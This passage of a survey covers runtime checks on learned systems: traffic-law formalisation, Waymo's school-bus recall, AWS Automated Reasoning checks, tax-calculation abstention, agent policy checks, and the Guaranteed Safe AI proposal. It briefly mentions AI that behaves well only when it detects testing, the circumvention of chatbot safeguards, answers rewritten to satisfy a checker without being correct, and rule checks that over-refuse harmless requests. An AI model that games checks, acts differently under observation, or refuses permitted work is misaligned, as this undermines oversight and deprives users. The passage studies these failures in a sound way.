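The error detectors behind the newer rules also missed most errors. On average, they flagged only 19% of the wrong detections, though 74% of the detections they flagged were wrong. These detectors measured how far a detection's internal features lay from those of typical examples. Older rules used written conditions, such as an object being much larger or smaller than others of its class. In one test, only 4.7% of the detections flagged by either kind of rule were flagged by both. Using both kinds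 together discarded too many correct labels and slightly lowered the F1 score.

An alarm is more useful if it also indicates which fallback to use. *Out of Distribution Reasoning by Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Logic Variational Autoencoder* (Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran, 2022) uses logical rules during training to make some of a network's internal numbers respond to rain and others to the surrounding city. The monitor can then raise a separate alarm for each. In simulated driving, it reached an AUROC of 0.98 for unfamiliar rain and 0.89 for an unfamiliar city. The researchers suggest that heavy rain could trigger a switch to a more cautious controller, while a rural road could return control to a human driver if nobody has analysed its hazards. However, the software uses the rules only in training, not on the road. If the network hasn't fully separated rain from surroundings, the monitor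 may raise the wrong alarm and trigger the wrong fallback.

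## Automated driving checked against traffic law

Whether a driver keeps a safe distance depends on how two vehicles move over several seconds, so a single photograph can't show it. Legislators wrote traffic law for people, who can judge for themselves how much room is enough. Before software can check whether a car obeys a statute, engineers have to turn the statute into formulas about measured positions and speeds.

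### Turning a statute into a formula

German traffic regulations require drivers to keep a large enough distance from the vehicle ahead to stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a system that checks driving decisions made by a language model, replaces "large enough" with a threshold that depends on both vehicles' speeds and the rear car's reaction time. One way to calculate such a threshold is to subtract the front vehicle's stopping distance from the rear car's:

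*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*c*)

Here *v*, *t* and *b* are the rear car's speed, reaction time and braking strength, and *u* and *c* are the speed and braking strength of the vehicle ahead. If both are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the rear car reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², and the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s², the threshold is 9 + 75 − 56.25 = 27.75 m. With equally strong brakes, it is 9 m, or 30 m with a human reaction time of one second. The rule of thumb for German drivers, half the speedometer reading in metres, gives 54 m.

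The words "large enough" don't determine which of these figures is right. Engineers choose the reaction time and the braking strengths, and a court could interpret the words differently. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) notes that Rizaldi and Althoff used a theorem prover to prove their definition of safe distance correct. Such a proof can show that the formula gives a safe distance if the chosen values are right, but not that a judge would accept those values.

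The rule also needs an exception, because another driver can cut in and leave too little room through no fault of the car behind. Exceptions like this are easiest to write in temporal logic, which adds expressions such as "always", "until" and "at some time in the last three seconds" to ordinary logic. Maierhofer and colleagues, from Matthias Althoff's research group in Munich, used it in 2020 to formalise German rules for motorways. A simplified version of the distance rule is

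always (B is ahead in the same lane, and B has not cut in during the last 3 seconds → distance to B ≥ *d*)

where the three seconds are an illustrative figure. Imagine that B cuts in 15 m ahead of the car in the example, which needs 27.75 m. Without the exception, the check would fire at once. With it, the car has three seconds to make room. If it brakes gently at 1 m/s² while B keeps its speed, it slows to 27 m/s and the gap grows to 19.5 m. The threshold has meanwhile shrunk to 12.6 m because the car is now slower than B, so the car passes with 6.9 m to spare. Some versions of temporal logic calculate this margin as well as a verdict, so a monitor can see it shrinking before the car breaks the rule.

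During those three seconds, the car is obeying the rule but isn't safe, because it would hit B if B braked hard immediately after cutting in. A check against the equations of motion would flag this danger and the legal check would not, so one can't replace the other.

Engineers also have to define when a cut-in begins, for example when B's first wheel touches the lane marking or when the whole vehicle is across. At motorway speeds, this choice can move the start of the three seconds by a second or more. The grounding step then has to recognise the chosen moment from sensor data.

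The driver in front may not brake hard without good reason, a phrase that is harder to define. An engineer could define hard braking as more than 2 m/s² and count as a good reason only a vehicle or obstacle ahead that requires it. The check would then flag a driver who braked for a deer that the sensors missed. Adding animals to the list wouldn't cover other unlisted reasons, such as a ball rolling out from between parked cars. Engineers can at least choose a cautious number for "large enough", but "good reason" has no cautious definition, because a strict one would prohibit necessary braking and a loose one would allow dangerous braking.

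Researchers have formalised only parts of the law. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) lists work on selected German laws for interstate roads, dual carriageways and intersections, and on some rules for ships. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) found only one earlier project that had covered junctions.

### Predicting other drivers from the law

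Traffic law can also serve as a world model, because it describes how other people are supposed to drive. An automated car has to assume something about how others will drive. If it prepared for everything other vehicles could physically do, it couldn't use an ordinary two-way street, where any oncoming car could swerve across the centre line within about a second.

Pek and colleagues (2020), also from Althoff's group, used traffic law to limit which movements by other road users a car must plan for, in a method they call online verification. While the car is driving, software calculates everywhere that others could lawfully go in the next few seconds. It accepts a plan only if the car can avoid all of those places and still has a safe stop available. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a similar safeguard, in which every part of the software that proposes a movement must also supply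 an emergency manoeuvre. A separate check confirms that this manoeuvre wouldn't cross any place that others could reach under worst-case assumptions.

Assuming that other drivers obey the speed limit can determine whether a left turn is acceptable. Suppose the car needs four seconds to cross the oncoming lane, an approaching vehicle is 60 m away, and the speed limit is 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). A driver who obeys the limit needs at least 4.3 seconds to arrive, so the turn is acceptable. Without that assumption, the car would have to wait, because a driver who accelerated from the limit at 3 m/s² could arrive in 3.2 seconds.

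The car can check this assumption at run time by measuring the other vehicle's speed. If the vehicle is doing 17 m/s (61 km/h), its driver has already broken the limit, and the software stops assuming that this driver will obey it. Even without accelerating, the vehicle would now arrive in 3.5 seconds, so the car stays out of the lane. The software still assumes that the other drivers will obey the limit. Engineers would probably allow some tolerance, because on many roads a strict limit would classify most drivers as lawbreakers and leave little of the model in use.

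This check works only if other drivers break the law early enough for the automated car to respond. Once the car has entered the oncoming lane, it can't safely stop there, so its last decision before entering has to cover the whole crossing. If the other driver starts speeding a second later, the alarm comes too late, as it did for the car on the wet road. Someone who runs a red light may also give no sign of it until it is too late. The guarantee is therefore mainly that the automated car won't cause a crash with drivers who obey the law.

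### When one rule has to give way

When a delivery van blocks a lane beside a solid centre line, a car can't continue without crossing the line. A human driver would normally wait for a gap and cross. A strict check would classify that as a violation, even though the alternative might be to sit behind the van for half an hour.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules ordered by priority, although some pairs may be unranked. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it, so the software can compare plans even when every plan breaks some rule. With a strict ranking, the software compares plans on the most important rule first and uses the next one only to break a tie.

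An invented rulebook for the van might put keeping clear of other vehicles first, not staying blocked for more than 30 seconds second, and staying behind the solid line third:

| Plan | Clearance missing | Time blocked beyond 30 s | Distance driven over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van to leave | 0 m | 270 s | 0 m |
| Cross now, ahead of an oncoming car | 10 m | 0 s | 25 m |
| Cross after the oncoming car has passed | 0 m | 0 s | 25 m |

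The first rule eliminates crossing now. The second ranks crossing later above staying behind the van, so the car waits for the oncoming vehicle to pass and then crosses. Without the 30-second threshold in the second rule, the car would cross a solid line to save two seconds behind a cyclist. If not crossing the line always took priority over avoiding delay, the car would never get past the van.

When some rules outrank others, a violation isn't always a fault. The designers intended the car to cross the line to pass the van, so an alarm every time would mostly be a nuisance. A monitor can instead record which rule the car broke and which higher rule, if any, required it. Crossing the line when no higher rule requires it suggests a fault. A sudden rise in justified crossings is also suspicious, because the software may have started detecting obstructions that aren't there.

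### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side while children get on or off. Texas officials' summary of the law, in Fox 7 Austin's *TxDOT urges drivers to reduce speeds, eliminate distractions near campuses and bus stops*, requires drivers in both directions to stop for these signals unless a median or unpaved strip separates them from the bus. They must stay there until the bus moves, the lights go off or the bus driver signals that it is safe to proceed. Leaving aside the time a car needs to brake, the rule is

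always (the bus is signalling and no median separates it from the car → the car stays stopped until the bus moves, its signals go off or its driver waves the car on)

This rule contains no phrase as vague as "large enough". Its most important word is "until", because a car that stops but then leaves too soon still breaks the rule.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta passed a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus and stopped at first. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports Waymo's explanation that the car couldn't see the lights or the stop sign. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

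By late November, cameras on all of the Austin school district's buses had recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing the street, The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported.

### Two rules in the wrong order

Waymo filed a recall of the software in 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025. It explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its rules conflicted. Waymo had designed the cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. A car that was correctly waiting for a school bus could calculate that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive off to clear the way.

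The cars had included this feature for some time without trouble. Then a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. According to Waymo, this change caused the cars to misjudge whether they were blocking a bus. Its engineers found the problem in October while investigating a rise in the rate at which cars passed extended stop arms. Between 5 and 17 November, they updated the fleet so that moving out of the way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a signalling bus.

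On this account, there were two faults, and either one alone might have done no harm. Before August, accurate predictions had hidden the bad ranking because the software rarely classified a car as blocking a bus. A good ranking would have made the bad predictions harmless. Testing each feature separately could easily have missed the combination. The episode also shows why developers should retest a rule after changing a component that only supplies information to it.

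A separate check on the finished plan would probably have caught these cases. The cars had already recognised the bus and were yielding to it, so a monitor applying the "until" rule to the same information could have blocked the command to drive off. The recall report does not mention such a monitor.

The explanation doesn't cover everything. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from 25 September to 14 November, but the Austin district alone counted 19 passes. The defect concerned cars that were stopped or stopping, but NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* (2025) described videos in which some cars didn't stop at all. According to Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026), Atlanta's schools dated their nine incidents from May 2025 onwards, so any that happened in May came three months before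 the faulty release.

### A wrong answer from a person

The passes continued after the correction. The Austin district reported one on 1 December, and its total had reached 23 by late January. The NTSB opened its own investigation that month. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the agency's preliminary findings and describes a pass on 12 January 2026 in detail.

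On a road with no median, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still extended. Nobody was hurt. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the worker replied.

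The ranking of rules can't explain this incident, because the car was right to stop and left only after it received false information. The monitor proposed above wouldn't have helped either, because driving on satisfies the rule when "signals active" is set to false. The car treated one person's answer as final. The NTSB hasn't explained why the worker got it wrong. The picture might have been poor, or the worker might have been in a hurry.

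A wrong "No" from the worker is much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because the car may drive into a child rather than wait a little longer behind a bus. A safer design would require stronger evidence for leaving than for staying, such as a second person's agreement or several seconds of video showing no lights and no stop arm. A second person looking at the same unclear picture might make the same mistake, so the video would be the better safeguard if the car's cameras had a clear view.

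Waymo was also working on recognition by then. Lung and Carlson (2026) reported in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that the company met the Austin district in December to discuss collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that Waymo didn't think the ranking was the whole problem, although the meeting could simply have been extra caution.

### Whether the correction worked

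In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into the recall, covering 2,895 vehicles. It said most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the remedy. The query is meant to establish what caused those incidents and whether the remedy was adequate. Opening it isn't a finding that the remedy failed. Waymo responded that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

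The fact that most incidents came after the correction doesn't show whether they became less frequent, because the period after the correction was much longer than the period before it. If a fleet had 10 incidents in two months and then 15 in the next nine school months, most would have come after the correction, yet the monthly rate would have fallen by two-thirds. The real totals aren't public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, notes that NHTSA marked them as confidential.

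Austin's figures suggest an improvement. The district counted 19 passes in roughly the first three months of the school year and four more in the next two, which included the winter holiday. But these figures are hard to reconcile with NHTSA's statement unless many of the later incidents happened after January, took place in other cities or came from Waymo's own records. A lack of citations is also weak evidence of improvement, because a camera or police officer has to record a pass before anyone can issue a ticket, and schools close for the summer.

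Waymo's chief safety officer said he was confident that the cars were safer than human drivers around school buses. The Austin district had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August 2025, and Waymo's 19 passes equaled about 0.3% of that number. The comparison means little without knowing how often Waymo's cars and other vehicles met a stopped bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how often its cars had met one, how they detect one, when a car or a remote worker may decide to pass one, and how Waymo monitors whether its cars obey the signals (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

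Even a low rate might not justify continuing to drive near buses while the cause was unknown. The district asked Waymo to suspend service during school pick-up and drop-off, and Waymo refused. The district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the company had paid every ticket on time, so it knew about the violations as they accumulated. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to suspend operations once it has documented proof that its cars are breaking the rules of the road. Waymo could have set a limit in advance, such as three confirmed passes in a month, after which its cars would avoid school-bus routes at those hours until engineers had found the cause. Such a limit doesn't depend on a car recognising the bus, because the evidence comes from the buses' own cameras.

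## Language-model answers checked against written rules

A company whose chatbot answers questions about its staff handbook already has written rules, but they are in English. The handbook and the chatbot's answers both have to be translated into formulas before software can compare them. Researchers formalised German traffic law by hand. Language models can now produce a first translation automatically, which makes the method practical for an ordinary leave or refund policy but adds a learned step that can go wrong.

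Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a check of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. It became generally available in August 2025.

### From a handbook to a verdict

As AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains, the service first extracts variables and rules from the customer's document. One of its sample rules is

full-time and more than 12 months of service → eligible for parental leave

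The translation depends heavily on the plain-English description of each variable. If the description of the service variable is only "How long the employee has worked", a language model may not convert "2 years" into 24 months. A better description gives the unit and tells the model to convert.

When the chatbot answers a question, several language models translate the exchange into premises (what the employee stated) and claims (what the chatbot concluded). A solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a list of formulas, then checks whether each claim can be false, and whether it can be true, when the rules and premises hold. If the claim can't be false, it follows from the rules and premises. If it can't be true, it contradicts them. If it can be either, they leave it undecided.

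The parental-leave rule can produce each of the main verdicts:

| What the employee states or asks | Chatbot's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months of service | Eligible | Valid: the claim follows |
| Full-time, 18 months of service | Not eligible | Invalid: the claim contradicts the rule |
| Full-time, length of service not given | Eligible | Satisfiable: undecided |
| Both full-time and not full-time | Eligible | Impossible: the premises contradict each other |
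| Full-time, "2 years", which one model translates as 24 months and another as 2 | Eligible | Translation ambiguous |
| Whether dogs are allowed in the office | Allowed on Fridays | No translations |

A further verdict, "too complex", covers text that is too long or complicated to process.

"Invalid" and "no translations" call for different responses. If the rule and the translation are right, an invalid answer is wrong, and the service lists the rules it breaks so that the chatbot can rewrite it. The answer about dogs may well be right, but the policy has no terms for dogs or offices, so the check can't support or refute it. A person should answer that question, because it is outside the range in which the company can vouch for the chatbot. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding* notes that "no translations" can also mean that the policy lacks a variable it should have, in which case somebody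 needs to extend the policy.

A claim is usually undecided because a fact is missing. The solver gives one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, such as 18 months of service and 6 months, so the chatbot can ask the employee which applies.

The rule also states only what is enough for eligibility, not what is necessary, and a human reader might not notice this gap. If the chatbot tells a full-time employee with six months of service that she is eligible, the verdict is "satisfiable", although most people would take the handbook to exclude her. To get "invalid", the company has to add a second rule that nobody else is eligible, and that rule will be wrong if another page of the handbook makes an exception.

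### What Amazon's accuracy figures measure

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The company repeated the figure that November in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). The published evidence comes from Amazon's own researchers. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, reported a soundness of 99.2%, and An, Bayless and colleagues reported 99.4% in a later version under the same title. They define soundness as

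1 − (wrong answers approved) / (all answers checked)

A check that approved nothing would score 100%. In the later test, Amazon's check approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, so the advertised figure would be about 15% if "detecting correct responses" meant the share of correct answers it approved. An and colleagues acknowledge this and say that soundness is an incomplete measure without the share of correct answers approved.

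They started from questions with known answers about 59 documents. They made wrong answers by removing a condition, reversing the conclusion or merging contradictory conditions. Running every example three times gave 1,131 decisions about correct answers and 558 about wrong ones. Nobody had corrected the automatically extracted rules. The table compares Amazon's check with a panel of three language models that judge the answer directly, and with LINC, an earlier system that also translates text into logic.

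| Method | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Soundness | Wrong among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| Amazon, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 6.8% |
| Amazon, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Three judges, unanimous | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 1.3% |

A third of all the answers were wrong, but only 5.6% of those approved by Amazon's check were. The panel of judges had a slightly higher share of wrong answers among its approvals, but it approved more than twice as many correct answers. An and colleagues argue that their customers, who run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day, care most about the share of all requests that end in a wrong approval. The panel produced three times as many wrong approvals as Amazon's check. LINC produced the fewest wrong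 approvals but failed to translate 696 of the 1,689 examples.

Most chatbots are presumably wrong less than a third of the time. If 500 of 10,000 answers were wrong and the check kept the same rates, it would approve about 1,420 correct answers and nine wrong ones. The other 8,570 or so would need a fallback.

Amazon's preferred fallback is to send the verdict back to a language model to rewrite the answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of rewriting raised the share of answers judged valid from 9% to 46%. The check that guided the rewrites also judged the results, so some of the gain could come from answers that satisfy the check without being correct. A small test suggests that Amazon's check is less prone to this problem than other methods. For 14 questions that the documents couldn't answer, it approved only one answer after up to ten rewrites, while the three-judge panel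 approved nine and three other methods each approved all 14.

Correcting the rules by hand can also help. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of corrections raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and cut the number of wrong answers approved from two to none. The test contained only 18 wrong answers, so the result would be consistent with a true approval rate for wrong answers of up to about 15%. The researchers had also used some of the test questions while correcting the rules.

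One alarm in this study came from faulty rules rather than a bad answer. The policy first denies refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and later grants them to passengers who were denied boarding. The extracted rules contained both statements but didn't mark the second as an exception to the first. When the chatbot correctly told a passenger who had been denied boarding that he could have a refund, the verdict was "impossible", because the rules led to contradictory conclusions about his case. The researchers report that this verdict consistently pointed to faulty rules and that rewriting the answers never resolved it.

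Independent measurements of the service's accuracy are hard to find. The consultancy tecRacer tried the service in *The cure?* (2025) and called it "complicated", but repeated Amazon's accuracy claim. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) also relies on the published figures, and warns that the people who review the formal rules can become the least reliable part of the process. Reviewing the rules for a long document is a lot of work. Amazon's software, for example, turned 274 pages into 1,467 rules.

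### An exact solver and an inexact translation

An example from An and colleagues shows why a solver is useful. Low-season entry to a park costs $37.50. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover up to half the price with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar and come in blocks of five. Using credits reduces the senior discount to 25%. A 10% tax applies "to the final expense". A chatbot tells a senior that $35.40 isn't enough.

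Without credits, the visit costs (22.50 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75, which supports the chatbot's answer. With credits, the price before tax rises to $38.125, but the visitor can buy $15 of credit for $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash. With tax, that comes to $35.34. The solver found this combination and returned "satisfiable". Two of Anthropic's Claude models wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer when asked to judge it directly.

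The verdict still depends on how the translation treats "the final expense". If the tax applies to the full price of $38.125 rather than to the money the visitor spends, the total with credits is $35.94, and the chatbot was right. The solver calculates exactly under either reading, but it can't determine which one the park intended.

Amazon's main protection against bad translations is to have three language models translate the same text and use the solver to check whether the translations mean the same thing. By default, all three must agree. In the test above, this cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also lost almost half of the correct ones. Such losses are to be expected. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026), which concerns proofs about computer programs, reports a manual check in which a language model had translated 83.3% of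 108 steps correctly. Three translators with that accuracy and independent errors would all be right only 58% of the time.

Checking whether models agree catches only the mistakes they don't share. Models that receive the same ambiguous sentence may all misread it in the same way, as with the networks that recognised road signs. Disagreement can still reveal problems in the document itself. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applied repeated translation to requirements for medical devices and found that it exposed ambiguities, which an engineer can then remove.

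Testing the rules by their verdicts can miss errors. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) deals with wrong translations that receive the same verdict as the correct one. For instance, if the leave rule required fewer than 12 months of service instead of more than 12, an employee who gave no length of service would still get "satisfiable". Testing specific cases exposes the error better. A full-time employee with 13 months should be eligible, but that doesn't follow from the reversed rule. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* automates this by having a language model generate concrete cases and a solver test the general formula against them.

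One clear advantage of explicit rules over a learned judge is that deleting a rule reliably changes the verdicts that depend on it. *LPG* (2026) tested whether this is also true of language models that read a policy and judge whether a text violates it. The researchers removed the violated rule, which made "safe" the correct verdict. A general-purpose model switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned at length first, but DynaGuard-8B, a model built for the task, switched in only 36%. If a company using DynaGuard relaxed a rule, the model could therefore continue to apply the old one.

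In *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026), language models answer narrow questions about a contract, and formal rules determine the verdict. Separating the two steps makes the policy's logic easier to inspect, update and test, but it doesn't make the whole process exact, because if a model misreads a clause, the software applies the rules to the misreading.

### Tax calculations that can end in abstention

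Tax law is a good place to study when a system should refuse to answer, because errors and refusals both cost money. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, used the SARA dataset, which contains nine sections of the US tax code, edited to be self-contained and unambiguous. They chose the 100 of its 376 invented cases that ask how much tax somebody owes, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right to the nearest dollar.

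In the simplest method, a language model reads the law and the facts and calculates the tax directly. In the second, it translates both into Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for the answer. *DeonticBench* (2026) gives an example from SARA, in which a surviving spouse with a taxable income between $36,900 and $89,150 pays $5,535 plus 28% of the amount above $36,900. For an income of $50,000, the program returns $9,203. The program does the arithmetic reliably, but its answer is wrong if the model puts the taxpayer in the wrong category.

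The third method starts from a handwritten Prolog version of the law. The model translates only the taxpayer's facts into Prolog, using five similar cases and their correct translations as examples.

The system abstains if a program fails to run, produces output in the wrong form or takes more than ten seconds. In a stricter version, it also abstains unless two runs give the same answer. Jurayj and colleagues priced each outcome as follows:

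- overstating the tax costs the whole amount overpaid
- understating it by more than $5,000 or 10% of the true tax, whichever is larger, costs 20% of the shortfall
- abstaining costs $270, the average American's cost of filing a tax return
- anything else costs nothing

If the true tax is $30,000, an answer of $31,000 therefore costs $1,000, an answer of $22,000 costs $1,600, and an answer of $26,000 costs nothing. The average cost over all 100 cases is the lowest price a company could charge for the service and still cover its users' losses, excluding the cost of running the models, which is under $1 a question. A system that always abstained would cost $270.

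| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct calculation | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5, translates law and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5, law translated by hand | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| The same, two runs must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |
| GPT-4.1, law translated by hand | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| The same, two runs must agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |
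| o3, direct calculation | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,431.84 |
| o3, translates law and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47.43 |

All three models are from OpenAI. When GPT-5 calculated the answers directly, it got 76 cases right but still cost more than never answering. When it translated the law itself, it got fewer right but cost less than half as much, because it abstained in a third of the cases and its mistakes cost less. Even when GPT-5's programs ran and produced an answer, 13 of the 66 were wrong.

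In the article's text, the lowest cost, $15.78, is for two agreeing runs, but in its results table that figure is for a single run, and the figure for two is $29.28. For GPT-5, five abstentions account for $13.50 of the $15.78, and nine wrong answers account for the other $2.28 per case. Requiring two runs to agree reduced the wrong answers to six, but under this formula they still cost $2.28, and the extra abstentions added $13.50. For GPT-4.1, requiring agreement cut the cost of errors from $234.49 per case to $2.28. Most of the original cost came from a few very large mistakes, which the second run exposed.

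The margins of error for GPT-5's two figures overlap, so the test can't establish that one run is cheaper than two. An operator who can't rule out a rare, expensive mistake may reasonably prefer to pay for the second run. Agreement between different methods can be stronger evidence. GPT-4.1's direct calculation matched the result of its program, which used a hand-translated version of the law, in 47 cases, and all 47 answers were correct. But the system had to abstain in the other 53, and the same combination with GPT-5 still missed five errors.

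These costs depend on favourable conditions. Jurayj and colleagues did not count the work of translating the law by hand, and real tax law is ambiguous and not self-contained. Their formula also treats an understatement of up to $5,000 as harmless, although the taxpayer would still owe the money.

### Drug names and directions

Checks can be simpler in medicine because reference lists of drugs already exist. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* describes MEDIC, a system that suggests wording for prescription directions. It extracts up to nine components from the prescription and compares them with a catalogue of medicines. If the extracted verb is "apply" but the catalogue has "take" for that tablet, MEDIC makes no suggestion. For many drugs, the catalogue contains only some of the nine components, so MEDIC can miss a mistake in the others.

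Drug-safety teams, which collect reports of side effects, can apply a similar check to drug names. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a systematic review, cites a position paper by Hakim and colleagues on guardrails for this work. According to the review, narrow tasks with a reference standard, such as screening for errors in directions, are closer to practical use than fully automated judgements about drug safety.

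A check that only confirms that every drug name in a summary is in the dictionary can miss a wrong drug. If a report mentions prednisone and a model's summary of it mentions prednisolone, the check would find nothing wrong, because both are real drugs. A better check uses the dictionary to list the drugs in the report and in the summary, then compares the two lists. Even this would miss a summary that named the right drugs but attributed the patient's rash to the wrong one.

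### Checking what an agent does

A tool-using agent is a language model that can act through other software, for example by cancelling a booking or issuing a refund. A check can run before an action takes effect. Part of the grounding is also easier, because a request to cancel booking 123 is already in a fixed format, whereas an answer in English must first be translated into one.

Checking some rules requires information beyond the request itself. The booking database shows whether a ticket is less than 24 hours old, but a customer's medical reason for cancelling may appear only in the conversation, which a language model then has to interpret. Other rules concern the order of actions, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing an address. *MANTRA* (2026) therefore builds checks for whole sequences of actions, and *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests each proposed action against a reviewed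 policy, trusted data and the record of earlier actions. *LEANGUARD*'s guarantee applies only if the formal policy and those data are correct.

Developers increasingly let language models write the formal policy. The method in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) first uses ordinary software to find syntax errors, contradictions and rules that can never have any effect. A second language model then compares the meaning of the rules with the original instructions. Yu's *NOMOS* (2026) found that rules extracted by a language model "are not safe to enforce mechanically", because software will carry out a faulty rule exactly as written. Most of the defects fell into a few recurring types, which simple software could detect without a solver or another language model. One remaining defect showed up only in records of past conversations.

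Writing such rules needn't take long. *Soteria* (2026) reports that it took a few hours for each of three benchmarks, two of which simulate customer service for an airline and a shop. The paper also describes correcting some wrongly encoded rules and adding missing ones while auditing the results. A company would have to fix its rules too, but it might find the errors only after an agent had acted on them.

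Strict rules can make a chatbot refuse more harmless requests, as benchmark figures for a related check on answers show. In *PL-Guard* (2026), a language model estimates the probability of each relevant fact, such as whether a request seeks dangerous instructions and whether the response supplies them. Written rules then combine these probabilities into a verdict. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests, the rules reduced the chatbot's compliance with unsafe requests from 22.0% to 0.5%, compared with 6.0% for a language model acting as judge. But the chatbot also refused 14.4% of harmless requests under the rules, compared with 5.2% under the judge. Another language model scored the results.

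Results for agents can also overstate a method's performance if the benchmark contains only rules that suit the method. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) acknowledges that its evaluation covers only violations that written rules can reliably detect, which would exclude violations of an instruction such as "be considerate towards upset customers".

### Wrong answers that break no rule

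A chatbot might tell the employee with 18 months of service that she is eligible for parental leave and that the company will pay her full salary for a year. The sample policy has no variable for pay, so the verdict "valid" covers only her eligibility. In a similar example from AWS's documentation, a student may hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". This can pass as valid if no variable records whether a note is fake.

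The service lists the parts of a text that it couldn't translate, and AWS advises customers to treat them as a warning. When a text contains several claims, the overall result is the worst individual verdict, but AWS's published ranking of verdicts leaves out "no translations". Software that reads only the overall result could therefore present the whole answer as verified even if parts of it weren't translated.

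The premises can be false too. The solver tests whether eligibility follows from 18 months of service, but not whether the employee has worked that long, which only the payroll records can show. It also cannot detect a change in the company's leave policy if nobody has updated the rules.

*Confident but unsupported*, a study of language models that assess whether drugs damage the liver, points out that a response can cite valid records and still overstate indirect evidence. A rule that every citation must exist would not catch this. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) uses formal rules only for constraints that software can decide exactly, such as whether the input data are complete and consistent. For free text, it combines rules with learned methods, which catch some of the remaining errors but can't offer the same guarantee.

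## The proposal to check advanced AI against a formal model of the world

The braking car and the tax calculator each had one narrow job, so people could write down most of the facts and rules that mattered. Some researchers want to check much more capable AI in the same way, including systems that might one day act in many parts of society at once. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general plan but does not report on a working system.

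They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in such AI. Testers can find failures, but a system that passes may still fail on an input nobody tried. ChatGPT, for example, was evaluated for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system could also recognise a test and behave well only while people were watching.

The proposed alternative has three parts:

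- a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

The AI can remain a black box. ModelPlex already worked this way for the braking car, but its world model needed only speed, distance and braking strength. The new plan requires a model of all the AI's future effects that matter for safety.

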